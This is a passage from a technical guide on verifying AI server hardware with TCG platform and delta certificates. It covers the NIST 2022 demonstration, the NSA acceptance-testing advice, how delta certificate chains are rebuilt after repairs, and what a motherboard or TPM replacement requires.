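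NSA's *Attestation Certificate Authority (ACA) and TPM Provisioning* describes HIRS as a prototype for testing and development, "not intended for production". HIRS has handled delta certificates since HIRS version 1.1, but NSA still lists support for version 2.0 platform certificates as under development. HIRS may therefore be unable to process certificates that paccor writes in the current format, so version 1.1 certificates are probably the safer choice for trying the two together.

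The HIRS provisioner can load the same collection programs that feed paccor. Using the same code for both lists removes most of the naming problems, but a fault in that code affects both lists. If a collection program failed to read GPU serial numbers, both lists would lack them and the server would pass with any eight H100s in it.

### The NIST demonstration of 2022

Diamond and colleagues tested the whole procedure at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first with laptops and then with servers. Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Intel and Seagate contributed hardware, and the NSA contributed HIRS. The servers were a Dell PowerEdge R650, an HPE ProLiant DL360 and a machine built on an Intel server board with three Seagate drives attached. None of them was a GPU server. Intel's tool scanned parts including CPUs, memory modules, drives and power supplies,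 but not GPUs.

The project followed a computer through three scenarios. In the first, the manufacturer, a reseller or the customer creates the certificate. In the second, an administrator receives a computer through a channel that nobody can vouch for and tests it before use. For this test, the team booted most of the machines over the network into a clean operating system, so the result did not depend on the preinstalled software. They also recommended keeping the machine on an isolated network until it passed. In the third, the computer is in daily use, and management software reruns the check and shows failures on a dashboard.

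Diamond and colleagues knew that repairs would cause trouble. They give the replacement of a broken component as a common case, and note that it leads to validation errors because the machine no longer matches its as-built list. Each group of machines had its own remedy:

| Machines | Remedy after a part changes |
|---|---|
| Dell and HP laptops, first phase | The administrator creates a new platform certificate |
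| Laptops checked with HIRS, second phase | Someone, generally the machine's owner, issues a delta certificate |
| Machines in Intel's program | The administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel's service regenerates the records |
| Dell server | A Dell technician records the new parts and Dell signs the new list |

Only the second remedy uses delta certificates, and the team describes it for laptops. For the Dell server, the machine in the project most like an AI server, the remedy was a new list from the manufacturer.

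The team also tested whether the software would notice a wrong part. For Intel's tools, they substituted the parts file of a different computer and later the wrong platform certificate, and validation correctly failed both times. For HIRS, they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the management software flagged the change. So the tools can detect that two lists differ. But the team did not swap any physical parts in these tests, so they did not test a replacement programmed to report the old part's serial number.

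Diamond and colleagues say their evaluation was neither a comprehensive test nor a red-team exercise, in which testers play the attacker. They warn adopters to expect gaps because some of the software was only a proof of concept.

Several of the gaps have since narrowed. The Trusted Computing Group published the final general registry in May 2023 and the storage registry in January 2024, both after the demonstration, so the team had less guidance on writing entries than issuers have today. The certificate format has moved from version 1.x to 2.1, and the group's 2026 requirements for suppliers now cover servers. Repeating the demonstration on an eight-GPU server, with delta certificates and real replacement parts, would be more informative than any of these documents.

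### The NSA's acceptance test

The NSA turned the second NIST scenario into purchasing advice. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide for Servers, Laptops, and Desktop Computers* (2023) recommends that an organization run an automated test on every computer it receives. The test has three parts:

- Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved startup software, is on
- the TPM is enabled and activated
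- the platform certificate is valid and matches the parts inside

A machine that fails should count as defective and go back to the seller. For this to work, the purchase contract has to require the certificate and state that machines must pass. It should also require any reseller that changes the hardware to issue a delta certificate. According to the guide, the TPM is typically an extra that the buyer must order on servers, and some manufacturers also sell the platform certificate as an option. A buyer who forgets either one can't verify the machine. Organizations that can't yet test every machine can begin with a pilot or a random sample.

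According to the NSA, most makers of servers, laptops and desktops already offered platform certificates in 2023. The NSA's guide doesn't give the number of those certificates that listed serial numbers.

The advice to return a mismatched server makes sense at delivery, when the seller is responsible for the mismatch. In a server that has been running for two years, a mismatch usually comes from a repair the operator requested, so returning the server would make no sense. The guide covers changes resellers make before delivery but gives no procedure for later changes.

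Parts of it are also out of date. It relies on version 1.1 of the certificate profile and on a PC firmware specification that the Trusted Computing Group has replaced. It describes SPDM, which lets a component prove its own identity, as a promising future technology and suggests that buyers prefer components that support it. Recent data center GPUs support SPDM, so a buyer of AI servers can now require it for the GPUs and keep it as a preference for other components.

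### Parts that misreport themselves

The comparison has a weakness that better registries can't fix, because most inventory values are text or numbers that a part, or the firmware, reports about itself. A match with the component list shows that the two descriptions are consistent, but not that the reported values are true.

Efinix, a maker of programmable chips, documents a PCIe controller whose configuration data includes a revision number and class code that the device itself can rewrite (*Revision ID and Class Code Register @0x8*). This is an ordinary feature, since one programmable chip can serve as many different devices, but it means that these fields are settings and not physical properties. Firmware Security's *Intel publishes PCIe Device Security Enhancements spec* (2018) reproduces Intel's warning that an advanced adversary can spoof both a PCIe device's identity and its stated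 capabilities.

Memory modules have the same problem. European academic researchers exploited it in the BadRAM attack, which they published in December 2024. Each module has a small chip that reports its size, maker and serial number when the machine starts, and on some modules this chip can be rewritten. Using equipment that cost about $10, the researchers changed the stated size so that a module appeared to hold twice its actual memory. The processor accepted the false size, so two different addresses led to the same physical memory. This let the researchers bypass protections that AMD builds into its server processors to keep a customer's data secret from whoever runs the machine.

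BadRAM required a memory module to report a false size, and the attack on the processor took skill. Faking a match with the component list would be much easier. Someone replacing MEM-5001 with a worn module could copy the maker, model and serial number from the original's chip to the replacement's, provided the replacement's chip was unlocked. The verifier would then find MEM-5001's details in the expected place.

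Comparing the SMBIOS tables with the management controller's inventory usually won't reveal a false serial number on a memory module, because both usually get their data from the same small chip. A second source helps more when an attacker would have to falsify it separately. For example, reading the inventory through the management controller guards against someone who has altered only the operating system.

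The TPM can sign measurements of the firmware, but it has no connection through which it could inspect a memory module or a GPU.

A mismatch is therefore stronger evidence than a match. Once the naming errors are ruled out, a serial number that isn't on the list almost certainly means a different part or a mistake in the records. A match rules out an honest but unrecorded repair, a packing error at the factory, or a thief who didn't reprogram anything. Those are probably the most common cases in a data center, so the check is still worth running, but it gives little protection against someone with access to the part, the right tools and a reason to hide the swap.

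Tests can expose some false claims about a component. AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks at startup whether two addresses lead to the same memory, and an operator can measure whether a supposed H100 computes as fast as it should. Such tests can't verify a serial number, so a worn H100 with a copied number would probably pass the same stress test as the original. A cryptographic challenge to the GPU itself could distinguish the two.

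## How a delta certificate records a changed part

After a technician replaces GPU-1004 with GPU-1009, the XE9680's platform certificate still lists the removed GPU, and editing the certificate would invalidate its signature. A delta certificate leaves the original certificate unchanged and adds a signed list of differences. The verifier combines the two to work out which parts should be in the machine now.

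Later repairs create a chain of delta certificates. The first delta has the original platform certificate as its base, and each later delta has the previous delta as its base, so the references lead back to the original.

The Trusted Computing Group designed the chain mainly for machines on their way to a customer. In its 2020 example, a manufacturer, a system integrator and a reseller each sign for their own work. The group also mentions "other entities" that change a machine after it leaves the factory, which would include a repairer.

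### What a delta contains

| Field | Content in a delta, under version 1.1 |
|---|---|
| Type | Delta platform certificate |
| Certificate serial number | The delta's own number |
| Holder | A reference to the base certificate |
| Issuer | Whoever signs the delta, often not the base's issuer |
| Platform manufacturer, model, version and serial number | The same as in the base |
| Security assertions | Not allowed |
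| Component list | Only the entries that changed, each with a status |
| Policy reference, revocation pointers | The delta issuer's own |
| Signature | The delta issuer's |

The issuer must give every entry in a delta certificate a status of "added", "modified" or "removed", and may not use this status field in an ordinary platform certificate.

A delta certificate differs most from the original certificate in its holder field. The original's holder field refers to the EK certificate, which ties the original to a TPM, while a delta's refers to its base certificate, so the delta is tied to the TPM only through the rest of the chain. A verifier that has a delta without its base can identify the machine only by the text of the platform fields.

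A delta certificate identifies its base certificate by issuer name and serial number, with no hash of the base's contents. This is normally enough, because an issuer must never give two certificates the same serial number. But if an issuer did reuse a number for a different base, every later delta would still appear to match it.

The type field matters because deltas and ordinary platform certificates have the same text label, "TCG Trusted Platform Endorsement". Software that reads the label and ignores the type could mistake a two-entry delta for the full certificate of a machine with two parts.

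A delta can also record changes to things other than parts. The issuer can add a reference to a new EK certificate, or update the web address where verifiers find the correct firmware measurements. The issuer can also add "properties", which are name-value pairs that it defines. A repairer could use one to record the repair order number, so that an auditor can find the paperwork.

### When someone may issue one

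In version 1.1, the Trusted Computing Group lets "any authorized entity" that changes a machine issue a delta, on these conditions:

- The change leaves the manufacturer's security claims about the trusted building block true.
- The machine still complies with the platform specification that the manufacturer built it to.
- The TPM, its EKs and their certificates stay as they were.
- The issuer has verified that the delta represents the change adequately and refers to the right base.

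Replacing a GPU or a memory module easily meets the first three requirements, since neither part belongs to the building block or the TPM. Replacing a motherboard makes them harder to meet, because the new board may come with a new TPM.

Under the condition on EKs, the group still lets the issuer of a delta create new EKs and certificates, as long as the original EK is kept. The issuer may not use the TPM command that changes the chip's seed, because that would destroy the EK that the original certificate relies on.

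The profile doesn't specify how the issuer should verify the change. The weakest method is to copy the serial number from the new part's label. A better one is to collect the server's inventory after the repair, compare it with the current component list, and check every difference against the repair order. If the order covers one GPU but the inventory also has an unfamiliar drive, the issuer should find out why before signing. A delta that recorded every difference without this check would certify the drive even if someone had swapped it in outside the repair.

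Nor does the profile specify who does the authorizing, so in practice this depends on the verifier's appraisal policy.

These conditions come from the 2020 text, for which the Trusted Computing Group published errata in December 2021 and March 2022. Version 2.0 also has errata. The basic design has carried over to the 2.x versions. Deltas have the same purpose in the group's summary of 2.1, and the same three statuses appear in the 2.x definitions that NSA Cybersecurity reproduces. These sources are good evidence that the structure is unchanged, but only weak evidence that the exact conditions are, so an issuer working under 2.1 should check each condition against the 2.1 text.

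### Rebuilding the current list

The 2020 text describes the chain but doesn't set out a procedure for combining it into one list. Its rules imply something like this:

1. Check the original platform certificate in the usual way, including the TPM challenge. Copy its component list as the working list, and treat the original as the current certificate.
2. Look for deltas whose base is the current certificate. If there are none, the working list is final. If there are several, stop.
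3. Check the delta against the current certificate.
4. Delete each "removed" entry from the working list. If an entry isn't there, stop.
5. Update each "modified" entry. If it's unclear which entry the issuer meant, stop.
6. Insert each "added" entry. If the list already has a part with the same details and serial number, stop.
7. Make this delta the current certificate and return to step 2.

The new list is the old list minus the removed parts plus the added ones, with any modifications applied. The verifier must count entries that have no serial numbers. If a delta removes one of six identical power supplies, the verifier deletes any one of the six entries.

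Step 3 consists of several checks:

| Check | Problem it catches |
|---|---|
| The signature is valid, and the policy accepts this issuer | A forged delta, or one from a stranger |
| The issuer hasn't revoked the delta, and its dates are current | A withdrawn or expired delta |
| The type is "delta" | A full certificate in the wrong place |
| The platform fields equal the base's | A delta for another machine |
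| There are no security assertions | A repairer making the manufacturer's claims |
| Every entry has a status | An entry that the verifier can't apply |

The verifier should report any deltas that are left over. They may belong to another machine, or a certificate between them and the original may be missing.

### One GPU, then two memory modules

In the example, Dell replaces the GPU in August 2026 and signs the first delta. In November two memory modules fail. Customers may replace those themselves, so the data center's staff do the work and the operator signs the second delta. The numbers are again invented.

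| Field | First delta | Second delta |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate serial number | 80001 | 12 |
| Issuer | Dell | The operator |
| Base | Dell, number 70001 | Dell, number 80001 |
| Platform | Dell, PowerEdge XE9680, SRV-0417 | Dell, PowerEdge XE9680, SRV-0417 |
| Validity | August 10, 2026 to February 28, 2046 | November 3, 2026 to February 28, 2046 |
| Removed | GPU-1004 | MEM-5007 and MEM-5019 |
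| Added | GPU-1009 | MEM-5033 and MEM-5034 |

The verifier starts with the 54 entries in certificate 70001. It finds one delta, number 80001, whose base is that certificate, and applies it. Then it finds one delta, number 12, whose base is 80001, and applies that. No delta has number 12 as its base, so the verifier stops.

| Parts | Original | After the first delta | After the second delta |
|---|---|---|---|
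| GPUs (8) | GPU-1001 to 1008 | GPU-1001 to 1003, 1005 to 1009 | GPU-1001 to 1003, 1005 to 1009 |
| Memory modules (32) | MEM-5001 to 5032 | MEM-5001 to 5032 | MEM-5001 to 5006, 5008 to 5018, 5020 to 5034 |
| Other parts (14) | As listed | No change | No change |

The list still has 54 entries, and every one should now match the inventory. If someone later put GPU-1004 back, the verifier would report a mismatch, even though the original certificate lists that GPU.

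Here the two deltas concern different parts, so applying them in either order gives the same result. Order matters when the part in the same position is replaced twice. If GPU-1010 later replaces GPU-1009, the third delta removes GPU-1009, which is on the list only after the verifier applies the first delta.

A delta is longer when a repair replaces several components. If a technician replaces the GPU baseboard with all eight GPUs attached, the delta needs nine removed entries and nine added ones.

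### When the chain doesn't fit together

Version 1.1 has no rules for faulty chains, so the verifier's developer must decide how to handle them. The safest general approach is to stop and report the problem, because a guess at one link affects every later list.

If the operator loses the first delta, the verifier has certificate 70001 and delta 12 but not the certificate that delta 12 uses as its base. Applying delta 12 to the original list would, in this example, give the right memory but the wrong GPU. The verifier can't determine what the missing delta contained, so it should request that certificate rather than skip it. The base reference includes no download address, so someone may have to search an archive or contact Dell. If nobody has a copy, the server needs an inspection and a new full certificate.

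**Removing an absent part.** If a typing error made the first delta remove "GPU-1040", which is not on the list, step 4 would fail. A verifier that ignored the failure would list nine GPUs for an eight-GPU server. The same failure can occur when the certificates identify a part's manufacturer differently, such as "NVIDIA" in the original and its PCIe vendor number, 10DE, in the delta, so the verifier should normalize both entries before comparing them.

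If a delta lists the wrong number for the added GPU, the chain still works, and the issuer can sign a further delta that removes the wrong entry and adds the right one. If it lists the wrong number for the removed GPU, verification stops at that delta and never reaches a later correction, so the issuer has to revoke the faulty delta and sign a replacement with the same base.

Two deltas form a fork when they have the same base, which can happen if two issuers work at the same time. For example, Dell might record the GPU and the operator the memory modules in the same week, both starting from certificate 70001. Each delta is accurate, but neither alone matches the server. Merging them would work here because they concern different parts. It would fail if one delta replaced GPU-1004 with GPU-1009 and the other replaced it with GPU-1010, since they can't both be right.

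The cleaner way to fix a fork is for one issuer to revoke its delta and reissue it with the other's delta as its base. The verifier should then skip any revoked delta that has a valid replacement when it counts deltas in step 2. Operators can prevent most forks by keeping a register of each server's newest certificate and letting only one repair at a time build on it.

### "Modified", or "removed" plus "added"

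A single "modified" entry can't fully record the GPU swap because it has room for only one serial number. If Dell entered the new NVIDIA H100's number, GPU-1009, the verifier couldn't determine which of the eight H100s in the old list the entry modified, because none of them has that number. If Dell entered GPU-1004 instead, the verifier would find the right line but wouldn't have the new number.

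Using a removed entry for GPU-1004 and an added entry for GPU-1009 avoids the problem. The delta then contains both serial numbers, so anyone can search the deltas for GPU-1004 to find when it left the server. "Modified" can work for a part that the server has only one of, such as the motherboard, but the old serial number is then only in the base certificate, and an auditor has to look it up there.

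Recording a replacement as one part "removed" and another "added" works only if the issuer includes serial numbers, which are optional in delta certificates too. Without them, a delta that removes one NVIDIA H100 and adds another changes nothing that a verifier can check.

Using two entries has a small disadvantage. The second delta in the example removes two memory modules and adds two, without recording which new module replaced which old one. This doesn't affect the parts list, but an operator who needs the pairing can issue a separate delta for each part or record the pairing in the repair log. NSA Cybersecurity's definitions for the 2.x versions also give each trait an optional description, where the issuer could write "replaces MEM-5007".

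"Modified" better suits a part that stays in the machine but changes in some way, such as network card NET-6001 getting a new firmware revision. Even then, it's unclear whether a modified entry replaces the whole old entry or only the fields it includes. If the issuer leaves out the serial number, one verifier might keep the old number and another might delete it. Issuers can avoid this by repeating every field, changed or not.

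### Where the wording is unclear

The 2020 text has two rules for a delta's expiry date. In its overview, the Trusted Computing Group requires the date to match the base's. In the detailed format, it only recommends that the date not come before the base's. For the example server, whose certificate expires on February 28, 2046, the rules compare like this:

| Delta's expiry date | Overview ("must match") | Detailed format ("should not precede") |
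|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Breaks the rule | Goes against the recommendation |
| February 28, 2046 | Complies | Complies |
| 2050 | Breaks the rule | Complies |

An issuer that copies the base certificate's expiry date satisfies both. A verifier can safely accept a later date, because the delta is useless once its base has expired. An earlier date does more harm. If the first delta expired in 2030, the chain would break there and the memory delta would become unusable too.

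Copying the expiration date may be difficult for a small repair company, since a repair in 2026 would need a signature that stays valid for almost 20 years. The company's own certificate authority may not last that long. This is a reason for the manufacturer or the operator to sign, even when a contractor does the work.

The group is also inconsistent about the profile version field. It variously treats the field as mandatory in a delta, recommended, optional, or required to be left out unless the delta follows a newer version than its base. No choice complies with all of these, so it makes sense for a verifier to accept a delta with or without the field and to assume the base's version if it's missing.

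The last of these options means that a chain can mix versions. A server that arrived in 2022 with a version 1.1 certificate could get a version 2.1 delta in 2027. The verifier then has to match a "removed" entry made of traits with an old entry made of fixed fields. The simplest solution is for the issuer to wrap the complete old entry in a single trait, so that the verifier compares two entries in the same format.

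In a certificate tree, the GPU baseboard may have its own certificate that lists the GPUs. A repairer could then record a GPU swap in a delta to either the baseboard's certificate or the server's. Using the baseboard's certificate keeps the record with the board if it moves to another server, but a verifier would have to look for deltas at every level of the tree. Version 1.1 introduced both trees and deltas, but its rules for deltas don't cover using them together, so an operator should choose one approach and require every repairer to follow it.

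### Revocation down the chain

An ordinary repair calls for another delta certificate and is not a reason to revoke an existing one. The Trusted Computing Group gives two reasons for revoking a delta: someone has compromised the certificate authority, or the issuer of the base certificate has revoked the base.

The second reason doesn't take effect automatically, because each issuer publishes only its own revocations. If Dell revoked certificate 70001, the operator's status service would still report delta 12 as good until the operator revoked it too. So the verifier has to check every certificate in the chain and treat every certificate after a revoked one as unusable. Revocation pointers are optional in deltas, as they are in the original, so a policy should require them from every repairer it accepts.

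This can invalidate accurate records. Suppose an attacker steals the key that Dell uses for deltas, and Dell revokes number 80001. The operator's memory delta is still accurate, but the certificate it builds on is no longer valid. Dell has to sign a replacement for 80001, and the operator then has to sign a replacement for delta 12 that refers to the new number. If the second delta in a chain of ten were revoked, nine would have to be reissued, perhaps by several companies.

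If a delta certificate is revoked, a verifier should treat the current component list as unknown until it receives a replacement certificate. It should not go back to the previous list. That list includes the old GPU, GPU-1004, so the repaired server would fail and a server with the old GPU reinstalled would pass.

### A long chain or a new certificate

An issuer can also sign a new full certificate after a repair, much like Dell's remedy in the 2022 NIST demonstration.

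The main advantage of a new certificate is that fewer things can go wrong. With ten deltas, a verifier has to check eleven signatures, trust every issuer and reach all of their revocation services. If each delta had an independent 1% chance of being lost, faulty or impossible to check, a chain of ten would fail about 10% of the time and a chain of twenty about 18%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk grows with every repair, and an issuer that goes out of business can leave a chain permanently unverifiable.

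Deltas let each company sign only for its own work. In the example, Dell vouches for the original parts and the new GPU, and the operator vouches for two memory modules. If the operator signed a new full certificate instead, it would vouch for all 54 entries, including CPUs that its staff never touched. It would also have to leave out the manufacturer's security assertions or repeat them without being able to check them. The new certificate would contain no history, so an auditor would need the old certificates to find out about GPU-1004.

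A reasonable compromise is to use deltas for individual repairs and have the manufacturer issue a new full certificate from time to time, for example after ten deltas or a major upgrade. An upgrade may require a full certificate anyway, because a delta can't change the platform's model or version. For example, if Dell considers the server a different model once it has different GPUs, the server needs a new full certificate.

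The operator should archive the old chain and make sure verifiers stop using it. Otherwise the server has two valid starting points, which can lead to different lists after the next repair.

### Tools

The NSA's *CLI Commands* lists three types of certificate that the agency's paccor tool can generate: base, delta and rebase. The name "rebase" suggests a new full certificate that replaces an existing chain. To create a delta, the user gives paccor a file listing the changed components, and paccor prepares and then signs the certificate.

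The signing key can be in a local file, on a hardware token or on a remote server, and paccor also accepts a signature made elsewhere. Remote signing suits repairs because a technician can prepare the delta certificate next to the repaired server while the key stays at head office, where someone can compare the delta with the repair order before signing it.

The "validate" command in paccor accepts the newest platform certificate along with any number of previous ones. It checks the signature, the format and whether the components match a list. NSA doesn't list revocation checking or the TPM challenge among these checks, so the operator has to do both separately. If the operator skips the signature or component check, the command reports a failure, so an automated system won't treat a partial check as a pass.

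HIRS includes the TPM challenge, but its support for the 2.x format is unfinished, so version 1.1 is the safer choice there for deltas too.

The verifier also needs the certificate chain, and one source is the server itself. tpm2-tools' *tss2_getplatformcertificates(1)* (2019) documents a command that returns all of a machine's platform certificates, including deltas, joined in one file. The command doesn't check the certificates, and it works only if the machine provides them, so someone has to add each new delta after a repair. Storing a second copy centrally is safer, because a repair can replace the drive or board that holds the first.

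Before relying on any of these tools, an operator should test them with a few deliberately bad chains, such as one with a missing delta, one with a fork and one that removes a part the server never had. The profile doesn't specify how a tool should respond to these chains, so two tools could follow it and still produce different results.

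## Replacing the motherboard or the security chip

Suppose the XE9680's motherboard fails in January 2027 and a technician fits a new one with its own TPM. The GPUs, CPUs and memory modules are the same, so nearly every part still matches the amended component list. The server fails verification anyway, because its platform certificate refers to the old TPM's EK certificate and the new TPM can't pass a challenge made with the old one's key.

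### Why a delta certificate can't record a new TPM

Under version 1.1, nobody may issue a delta certificate for a machine whose TPM has changed. The Trusted Computing Group explains that tampering with the endorsement key (EK) would break the binding between the base certificate and the TPM.

When a technician replaces a GPU, the verifier can still challenge the TPM and confirm that the whole certificate chain belongs to this machine, but when the TPM itself is new, nothing in the machine can pass that challenge. If a delta certificate could name a new TPM, the verifier would have only the issuer's word that a different key now identifies the same server. A repair company that the verifier trusted only to replace memory modules could then transfer the server's identity to any other machine.

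The format has room for such a delta because it has a field for references to new EK certificates. The group intends this field for additional EKs in the same TPM, but a careless repairer could use it to reference a new TPM's EK certificate, and software might read the result without an error. To be safe, a verifier should always challenge the TPM with an EK that the original certificate references, even if a delta adds others.

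The remedy is to issue a new platform certificate and revoke the old one. The group lists a replaced TPM as one reason a manufacturer "could" revoke a certificate, but it does not require revocation, set a deadline, or say who must tell the manufacturer. NVIDIA lets customers replace the TPM in a DGX H100 themselves, so an issuer might never learn that it should revoke a certificate.

### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 may change

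It's unclear whether the 2.x versions relax this rule. The Trusted Computing Group's summary of version 2.1 allows a certificate to cover "one or more unique Roots of Trust", but it doesn't mention replacing one.

Several roots of trust would make a safer rule possible. Suppose the certificate named both the TPM and a DICE identity in the management controller. If the TPM failed, the controller could still prove that it was the one named in the certificate, so a delta that replaced only the TPM could be tied to the original platform. This works only if the two chips are on different boards, because replacing a motherboard that holds both would remove them together.

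The other hint is the "rebase" certificate, which NSA Cybersecurity's *Profile Matrix* lists for version 2.1 but not for version 1.1. If a rebase is a new full certificate, as its name suggests, it is the kind of certificate a new TPM needs. But the matrix doesn't define the term, and the name alone isn't evidence that a rebase certificate is allowed to refer to a different TPM.

Key certificates, which the 2.x versions allow again, make a new certificate harder to avoid. If a key certificate certifies a key in the TPM, removing the TPM also removes the key that the certificate is about.

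A verifier built for version 1.1 should reject a delta certificate for a new TPM, so a new full certificate is the safer choice until an issuer has confirmed the rule in the 2.1 text.

### Which repairs change the EK

Version 1.1 has no separate rules for different board layouts. What matters is whether the EK survives the repair, which gives these results:

| Repair | EK afterwards | What the repair calls for | Best link to the old identity |
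|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard with a soldered TPM | New | New platform certificate | Platform serial number and unchanged parts |
| Motherboard, with the plug-in TPM moved to the new board | Same | Delta, if the manufacturer's security claims still hold | The TPM |
| Plug-in TPM alone | New | New platform certificate | Platform serial number and unchanged parts |
| Control board that carries the TPM | New | New platform certificate | Platform serial number and unchanged parts |
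| Control board without the TPM | Same | Delta | The TPM |
| GPU baseboard | Same | Delta | The TPM |

The size of a repair is a poor guide to whether it needs a new certificate or only a delta. Replacing the GPU baseboard along with all eight GPUs replaces most of the server's value, but a delta is enough because the motherboard and its TPM stay. Replacing a plug-in TPM requires a new certificate, even though it changes only one small module. The sample certificate doesn't include the TPM in its component list, so comparing parts against that list would show no difference.

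**Moving a plug-in TPM to a new motherboard** is the least certain case. The EK is unchanged, so the new board looks like any other changed component. But the manufacturer's security claims cover the trusted building block, which in the Trusted Computing Group's PC example includes the first startup code and the connection between that code's storage and the motherboard. A new board replaces both. The claims presumably still hold if the board is the same model and comes from the manufacturer with approved firmware. A repairer who can't confirm this shouldn't sign a delta certificate.

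Some servers have the management controller, and sometimes the TPM, on a separate control board. An operator needs to know whether the board holds the TPM, because the same repair order ("replace control board") leads to a delta certificate in one model and a new platform certificate in another. If a 2.x certificate names the management controller as a root of trust, replacing the controller raises the same problem as replacing the TPM.

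If the TPM is a function inside the CPU, replacing the CPU changes the EK, even though the motherboard stays where it is.

### Linking the old identity to the new one

A new platform certificate under version 1.1 refers to an EK certificate and has no standard field for identifying the certificate it replaces. An issuer could record the old certificate's serial number in a property it defines itself, but another company's verifier wouldn't check for it.

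The platform serial number is the obvious link between the two certificates, since the manufacturer can use the same one in both, but it is weak by itself. It is printed on the chassis, where anyone can read it. A replacement motherboard normally arrives without it, so the technician has to write it into the firmware, and someone could write the same number into a different server.

The other parts are better evidence that this is the same server. In the example, 47 parts with serial numbers should still match after the motherboard is replaced. To pass off another server as this one, an attacker would have to move those parts or fake their serial numbers. GPUs that can prove their own identity would strengthen this evidence.

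The order of the work matters too. If the old TPM still responds, for example because the fault is in a memory slot, the operator can do the following:

1. Challenge the old TPM and compare every part with the current component list just before the shutdown.
2. Have the supplier state in advance which EK certificate belongs to the TPM on the replacement board.
3. After the repair, challenge the new TPM and check that its EK certificate is the one the supplier named.
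4. Compare the parts again. Only the motherboard should differ.
5. Send both results to the issuer, which signs the new certificate and revokes the old one.

The second step prevents the technician, or someone who intercepts the shipment, from using a different board unnoticed. This step takes little work for the manufacturer if it records the EK certificate of each spare board when it builds the board. If the old motherboard has failed, the operator has to use the last stored result for the first step, and nobody can rule out a change between that check and the failure.

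Here is how the example server's records would change, again with invented numbers:

| Field | Old chain | New certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate serial numbers | 70001, 80001 and 12 | 70002 |
| Issuers | Dell, Dell and the operator | Dell |
| Holder of the full certificate | EK certificate 5501 | EK certificate 5502 |
| Platform serial number | SRV-0417 | SRV-0417 |
| Motherboard | MB-2001 | MB-2002 |
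| GPUs | GPU-1001 to 1003, 1005 to 1009 | The same |
| Memory modules added by the operator | MEM-5033 and MEM-5034 | The same |

The last row is awkward for Dell because the operator installed those two modules and signed for them in its own delta, but Dell would be signing for them in a new full certificate. Dell could have its technician check them during the repair. It could also leave them out and let the operator add them in a delta to certificate 70002, so that each company signs only for its own work.

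Reissuing the certificate is also a chance to move an older server to a newer format and a stronger signature. NSA Cybersecurity lists only RSA as typical for signing version 1.1 certificates. For version 2.1, its list includes the quantum-resistant ML-DSA-65, but not the stronger ML-DSA-87 that the NSA's draft rules require.

### What happens to the old TPM

The old TPM may still work after it leaves the server. If it does, it can pass the challenge with the old platform certificate, and a verifier that skipped the parts comparison would accept any machine containing that TPM as SRV-0417.

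Some manufacturers store the platform certificate in the TPM's own memory. ZPE Systems' *How to Validate the Platform Certificate* (2024) describes devices that do this. Storing it there is convenient while the TPM stays in place, but anyone who removes the chip also takes the certificate, and the replacement chip needs a new certificate written into it.

Revoking certificate 70001 solves most of this, provided verifiers check for revocation. The operator should also look for certificates that depend on it. The Trusted Computing Group lets a certificate authority copy fields from the platform certificate into the certificate for an attestation key. The attestation key's certificate would still describe the old TPM as part of an XE9680, and revoking the platform certificate doesn't revoke it. The operator also has to correct any list that links SRV-0417 to EK certificate 5501, and reissue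 any keys it had stored in the old TPM, such as those for a private network.

The verifier has to reject the old platform certificate, but it should not block the old EK altogether if the manufacturer refurbishes boards. A repaired MB-2001 will have the same EK in its next server unless someone replaces the TPM's seed, which changes the EK. The manufacturer would then issue a new platform certificate for that server that also refers to EK certificate 5501, and it would be valid.

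### Before the new certificate arrives

The server has no platform certificate that matches its hardware from the time it is repaired until the certificate is reissued. The failed challenge looks the same whether Dell replaced the motherboard that morning or somebody put a different server in the rack.

Dell's server tool may be of little help in telling these apart, because the version in the 2022 NIST demonstration skipped the parts comparison if the challenge failed, so the operator would get no list of what changed. The operator would have to compare the inventory with the old component list separately. One option is paccor, if it can read the certificate, because its documented checks don't include a TPM challenge.

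The operator could keep the server on an isolated network until the certificate arrives, but leaving eight H100s idle is expensive. A temporary exception is a reasonable alternative if it applies only to the new EK certificate, is based on a separate comparison of the parts, and expires after a few days. Turning off the certificate check for SRV-0417 would be easier, but then any machine reporting that serial number would pass.

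### What manufacturers do after service

The Trusted Computing Group's 2024 slides on supply chain assurance briefly describe certificate programs at Dell, HP Inc., HPE and Intel. The descriptions cover delivery but not reissuing a certificate after a repair. The slides' examples don't include Lenovo, Supermicro or Cisco, though these companies may have such programs.

In Dell's Secured Component Verification program for PCs, Dell collects the component data during manufacture, signs the certificate at the factory, and stores it on the local drive or in Dell's cloud. The customer checks the machine against the certificate on arrival. The version for PowerEdge servers, the family that includes the XE9680, is likewise meant to show that a server arrives exactly as Dell built it. A certificate on the local drive would still be there after a motherboard replacement but would no longer match the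 machine, so someone would have to replace that copy too.

The NIST demonstration is better evidence about service. A Dell technician collected the data on the new parts, and Dell itself signed the new list. The same arrangement would suit a new motherboard if the technician also collected the new TPM's EK certificate. It works less well when the customer installs a part, because no Dell technician is there to record it.

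HPE issues platform certificates for its ProLiant servers from Gen10 on, and offers an open-source checking tool, PCVT. Customers can boot a server from the tool's disc image, even on an isolated network. PCVT compares the hardware with the platform certificate and checks the server's IDevID, a separate cryptographic identity. If a repair removes the chip that holds the IDevID key, the server presumably needs a new IDevID as well as a new platform certificate. Customers can use PCVT to detect a failed check, but they can't sign a replacement certificate in HPE's name.

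Intel's remedy in the demonstration is to regenerate the records from a configuration that the administrator uploads. This is probably quicker than waiting for a technician, and it can cover parts the customer installed. But Intel would be relying on the customer's account of the repair, whereas Dell relies on its own employee or contractor. Anyone whose verifier accepts both companies' certificates should know about this difference, which can't be seen from the signatures alone.

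The operator can also issue the new certificate itself. It can confirm that the new TPM is in the server, as the profile requires of an issuer, but it can't vouch for the manufacturer's security claims. It doesn't need to build its own certificate authority. Trusted Computing Group's *First commercial CA to support trusted platform certificates* (2024) announced a cloud service that issues platform certificates, run by Cyber Defense Institute, a Japanese company owned by NEC. Such a service can sign the certificate, but someone on site still has to establish which TPM is in which chassis.

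A buyer of AI servers would do well to settle these points in the service contract:

- who signs the new certificate after a TPM or motherboard replacement, and within how many days
- whether the technician collects the new EK certificate on site
- whether the new certificate covers parts that the customer installed
- who revokes the old certificate, and what happens to the old TPM

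## How GPUs, memory and other parts prove their own identity

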